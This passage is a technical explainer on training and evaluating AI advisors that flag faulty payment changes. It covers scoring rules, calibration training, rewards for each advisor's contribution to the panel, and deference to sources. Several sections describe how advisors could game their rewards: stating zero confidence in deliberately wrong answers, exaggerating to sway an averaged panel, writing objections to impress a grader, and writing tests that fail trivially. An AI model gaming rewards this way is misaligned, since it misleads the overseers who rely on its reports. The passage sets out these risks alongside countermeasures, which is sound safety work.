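This is the reward for a correct objection minus the Brier penalty, as He and colleagues prove in the RLEC paper. The Brier score therefore gives every threshold from 0 to 1 equal weight, which doesn't suit an overseer whose threshold is 0.5%. If an advisor states 0.1% when the right figure is 1%, the overseer will wrongly release the change, but the expected Brier penalty rises by only 0.00008. Stating 60% when the right figure is 50% raises the expected penalty by 0.01, over 120 times as much, and usually doesn't change the decision.

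The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. It is much more sensitive near zero, and it penalises these two mistakes by 0.014 and 0.020. It needs a lower limit on stated probabilities, because stating 0% for a real fault would bring an infinite penalty.

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B with five proper scoring rules on 7,076 questions about news events. On 965 other questions, they measured calibration error, the average gap between stated probabilities and how often the events happened. The error was 11.0 percentage points before training, 4.3 after training with the logarithmic score, 5.7 with the Brier score and 9.5 with a rule that concentrates on probabilities near 50%. Overall accuracy differed less between the rules. The logarithmic score seems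 the better choice for rare faults, but the study is weak evidence for this because the test events were not rare (28.5% happened) and the main comparison used only one training run per rule.

### Training for calibration

Developers usually train reasoning models with a reward for right answers alone, which encourages guessing. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) introduced reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), which subtracts a Brier penalty from that reward. The penalty is the squared difference between the model's stated confidence and the outcome, scored 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states its confidence as p, the average reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². Because p² rises with p, the model still does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

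Under the logarithmic score, a deliberately wrong answer can score higher than an uncertain one. An answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would earn zero. An advisor that chose which fault to report could therefore name an absurd fault and give it a probability of zero. The developer can prevent this by scoring every advisor on the same fixed question, whether the change is faulty.

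RLCR and two later methods have reduced calibration errors considerably, but the errors remain larger on kinds of questions that the models did not train on:

| Study and model | Training | Calibration error, training subject (points) | Calibration error, other subjects (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | Correctness only | 37 | 46 |
| | RLCR | 3 | 21 |
| Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Qwen3-8B | Correctness only | 32 | 52 |
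| | RLCR | 14 | 31 |
| | CalibSFT, then RLCR | 9 | 18 |
| Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, Qwen3-8B | Correctness only | 32 | 48 |
| | RLCR | 16 | 22 |
| | RL-ARC | 15 | 17 |

In the study by Damani and colleagues, calibration training barely reduced accuracy on the training subject, with 62.1% of answers right compared with 63.0% without it. Others found a larger drop. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue that accuracy and calibration conflict when a model is overconfident, because the changes that improve its accuracy also tend to raise its confidence. Their method rewards the reasoning and the stated confidence separately. Across five mathematics tests, it matched the accuracy of training for correctness alone and cut the original model's calibration error from 43.5 points to 12.8.

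Wang and colleagues found another obstacle. Reinforcement learning can reward only the confidence levels a model tries, but three models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses, and RLCR mostly shifted Qwen3-8B between a few values it used often. Before reinforcement learning, CalibSFT fine-tunes the model on examples spread evenly across the range of confidence, which improved calibration for all five reinforcement learning methods they tried. But even their finest scale had steps of one percentage point, too coarse to express the overseer's 0.5%.

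RL-ARC trains a model to report its confidence in its answer and its confidence in its reasoning. It penalises a gap between the two when the answer is right, and any confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong. But the reward doesn't check the reasoning itself. A payment advisor that objected to a change because it predicted a double charge could still receive the full reward if the only fault was a rounding error.

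These methods need many cases with known outcomes, and 1,000 payment changes contain only 20 faults. A developer will probably train on a mix with many more faults, and then has to correct the advisor's probabilities. If half of the training changes are faulty, a well-calibrated advisor will assign a 94% probability to the kind of flag that is right 25% of the time in real use. Dividing its odds of about 16 to 1 by 49, the actual number of sound changes per faulty one, gives the correct odds of about 1 to 3. If the company finds only half of its faults, an advisor trained on its records will learn to state about half the true probability.

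### Rewarding what an advisor adds to the panel

A well-calibrated advisor may still only repeat what the others have said. The developer can discourage this by rewarding the advisor for its contribution, which is how much it improves the panel's score. Budescu and Chen use this measure to weight forecasters.

Suppose the other four advisors count as two independent voices, and the panel's estimate comes from multiplying likelihood ratios. Under the logarithmic score, the fifth advisor's flag then has these effects:

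| What the other four did | Panel estimate without the flag | Panel estimate with the flag | Reward if faulty | Reward if sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 0.09% | 1.4% | +2.76 | −0.013 |
| Objected | 84% | 98.8% | +0.16 | −2.61 |

A correct lone objection earns about 17 times as much reward as one that repeats what the others found. Lone objections increase the advisor's average reward if more than about 0.5% of them are right, so training encourages the advisor to keep raising them even though most are wrong.

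This reward can encourage dishonesty if the panel combines opinions badly. Suppose the panel takes a plain average, four advisors say 5%, and the fifth believes the right figure is 20%. The fifth has to say 80% to bring the average to 20%. An advisor that could guess the others' answers would learn to exaggerate. Multiplying likelihood ratios avoids this if the panel counts shared evidence only once. If the company prefers a plain average, it should score each advisor on its own probability and use the contribution only to choose which advisors to keep.

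### Training advisors when to give way

An advisor should keep its objection if the other four just repeat their approval, but drop it if reliable evidence shows that the bank rejects duplicate payments. Training against sycophancy, the habit of giving in to whoever disagrees, can make an advisor bad at telling these situations apart.

Yang and Yeung (2026) showed this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in *Resist, Update, Reject*. The model answered a question from a set of clues, and then a source asserted the opposite answer. Sometimes the source gave no evidence, sometimes it was reliable, and sometimes it was no more accurate than a coin toss. The researchers first used a common kind of training that rewards the model for resisting bare pressure and accepting testimony that comes with a justification. None of the training labels depended on how reliable the source was.

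| Training | Resisted bare pressure | Followed a reliable source | Rejected a coin-toss source |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 67% | 52% |
| Resistance only | 68% | 0% | 85% |
| Some weight on accepting testimony | 56% | 54% | 30% |
| Heavy weight on accepting testimony | 31% | 97% | 0% |
| Balanced examples labelled with reliability | 74% | 100% | 100% |

Changing the weight raised or lowered the model's deference to good and bad sources alike, and the model lost some of its ability to tell them apart.

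The balanced examples in the last row stated the source's reliability, r. If the model's confidence in its answer is p, it should switch only when r is greater than p. For example, if the source is right 75% of the time, a model that is 70% confident should switch, but one that is 80% confident should not. The examples covered many combinations of r and p, so the model couldn't succeed by always switching or never switching. On new cases it made the right choice 84% of the time, compared with 64% before training. It still switched somewhat too rarely, usually only when r was about 10 percentage points above p.

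Training the model to imitate correct responses didn't work, as it made the right choice only 50% of the time. It had to learn from comparisons between better and worse responses. When most of the training examples called for keeping a position, a Llama model tended to stop changing its position at all.

The trained model also relied too much on sources' claims about their own reliability. When an independent audit contradicted these claims, the model followed the audit only 25% of the time, compared with 46% before training. A payment advisor with this weakness could drop a correct objection because another advisor claimed to be 95% accurate. The company should therefore remove such claims from the discussion and supply reliability figures from its own records.

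### Training on agreement between models

True labels are expensive, so some researchers use agreement between models in their place. *LLMs as a Jury* tested this on school mathematics. A model wrote eight solutions to each of 6,000 problems, and the researcher fine-tuned it on those whose answers matched a target. The target was the model's own most common answer, the consensus of three other models, or the true answer. The table shows the gain in accuracy on a harder mathematics test, in percentage points:

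| Target answer | Model with 1.5 billion parameters | Model with 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own most common answer | +1.5 | +9.0 |
| Consensus of three other models | +4.5 | +8.5 |
| True answer | +5.5 | +10.5 |

Consensus between different models recovered about four-fifths of the gain from true labels at both model sizes. For the smaller model, it worked much better than the model's own consensus, which tends to reinforce its existing mistakes. The larger model did about as well with its own consensus. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences may be noise.

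Training a model on its own consensus can eventually make it less accurate. In *Learning from Consensus and Disagreement*, Guo, Yue and colleagues (2026) had a model answer each question ten times, then trained it with guidance from a solution that reached the most common answer. On one competition mathematics test, accuracy rose at first but fell sharply late in training. Accuracy stayed stable when the researchers used the true answers to remove questions whose most common answer was wrong. This suggests that the model was learning from errors it had repeated across its answers.

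The two studies don't isolate the effect of using different models. The jury study fine-tuned on a fixed set of solutions, while Guo and colleagues kept generating new ones from the model as it trained, which gave mistakes more chance to build up. Their filter also hardly changed the final average over five tests (53.9% with it and 53.7% without it for the larger model). A mild penalty on minority answers raised the average to 54.6% and slowed the decline, although the researchers accept that some minority answers are correct.

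A more basic problem with any reward based on consensus is that it penalizes a lone objector even when the objection is correct. If four copies label 1,000 payment changes, about 95% of their labels will be right, but they will mark four faulty changes as sound. An advisor that correctly objected to those four would lose points for the objections the company most needs. Consensus may be an easy way to improve general skills such as reading code, but training on objections should use test results and confirmed faults.

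### Keeping trained advisors different

Training that improves each advisor can still make the panel worse. In the earlier example, two advisors each missed 20% of faults, including 10.2% that both missed. If training lowers each miss rate to 15% but raises the correlation between their misses from 0.39 to 0.7, the share of faults that both miss will rise to 11.2%.

Training all five advisors on the same cases with the same reward could plausibly make their errors more correlated. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) points out that standard reinforcement learning can lead a model to put most of its probability on a single output. Starting with models from different developers helps, but their errors are often correlated even before this training.

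The developer could train each advisor on different past faults, keep at least one advisor out of the shared training, and measure how often the advisors miss the same fault before and after training. Giving the advisors different evidence may also help. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) cites a study in which agents that received separate pieces of evidence followed one another less than agents that all received the same evidence. Rewarding disagreement itself would be a mistake, because an advisor could earn the reward by objecting at random.

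### Objections written to impress the grader

If a person or another model scores objections by how convincing they are, advisors will learn to write convincing objections whether or not the faults they describe exist. They may cite more documents, describe worse disasters or use whatever phrases the grader likes.

Models are particularly poor at grading their own work. In *LLMs as a Jury*, a model scored its own candidate solutions to 674 olympiad problems from 0 to 10. The solution it rated highest was right 62% of the time, compared with 65% for its most common answer and 73% for the candidate that other models' answers supported.

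The payment company should instead reward what it can confirm. An objection could earn points when a test reproduces the double charge and an engineer agrees that the test is realistic. Without the engineer's check, an advisor could earn points by writing a test that fails for some trivial reason. The company should also reward each fault only once, so that an advisor can't earn more by describing the same fault in several ways. If small faults earn as much as serious ones, advisors will probably look for small ones, since they are easier to find.

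Rewarding an advisor for confirmed faults can still discourage correct warnings about rare events. Suppose an advisor warns that a slow response from the bank could cause a double charge. If the bank is never slow during the follow-up period, the double charge may never appear, and the advisor loses points for a correct objection. Random audits of dismissed objections reduce this problem, and the results should go back into the training data.

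### Testing the trained advisor

The company should test the advisor on changes that weren't used in its training. An overseer who can't retrain a commercial model can run the same tests whenever the developer updates it.

Measuring the share of faults the advisor catches requires a test set with many faults. If it catches 16 of 20, the true rate could plausibly be from 56% to 94%. If it catches 160 of 200, the range narrows to between 74% and 85%. Precision will look too high on such a set because faults are more common there than in practice, so the company should measure the rate of false alarms separately and calculate precision for the real base rate of 2%.

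Precision can fall even when training has helped. Suppose that before training, the advisor caught 80% of faults and raised false alarms on 5% of sound changes, and that after training it catches 85% and raises false alarms on 8%. Its precision drops from 25% to 18%. Out of 1,000 changes, it catches one more fault and raises about 29 more false alarms. If every flag leads to a $10,000 pause, the extra pauses cost about $300,000 and prevent a loss of $2 million.

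A calibration test needs to distinguish between low probabilities. The usual calculation sorts forecasts into ten equally wide groups, so everything from 0% to 10% falls into one group. An advisor could confuse 0.1% with 5% without the test revealing it. For payment changes, better groups would be below 0.5%, 0.5% to 2%, 2% to 10%, and above 10%.

The most direct test of a lone objector uses faulty changes that the other four advisors approved. It has to include sound changes they approved too, or an advisor that always objects would get a perfect score. Suppose there are 40 such faulty changes and 400 such sound ones, and the other four advisors are copies, so that a change they approve has a 0.43% chance of being faulty:

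| Fifth advisor | Faults caught | False alarms | Probability of a fault after its lone objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the majority | 0 of 40 | 0 of 400 | It never objects alone |
| Always objects | 40 of 40 | 400 of 400 | 0.43% |
| Before training | 12 of 40 | 20 of 400 | 2.5% |
| After training | 20 of 40 | 24 of 400 | 3.5% |

In this example, training helped the advisor catch more of the faults that the others missed, and its lone objections became stronger evidence. The copies miss about four faults in every 1,000 changes, so collecting 40 real ones would take about 10,000 changes. The company could add planted faults to reach that number sooner, but it should report results for real and planted faults separately, because planted ones may be easier to find.
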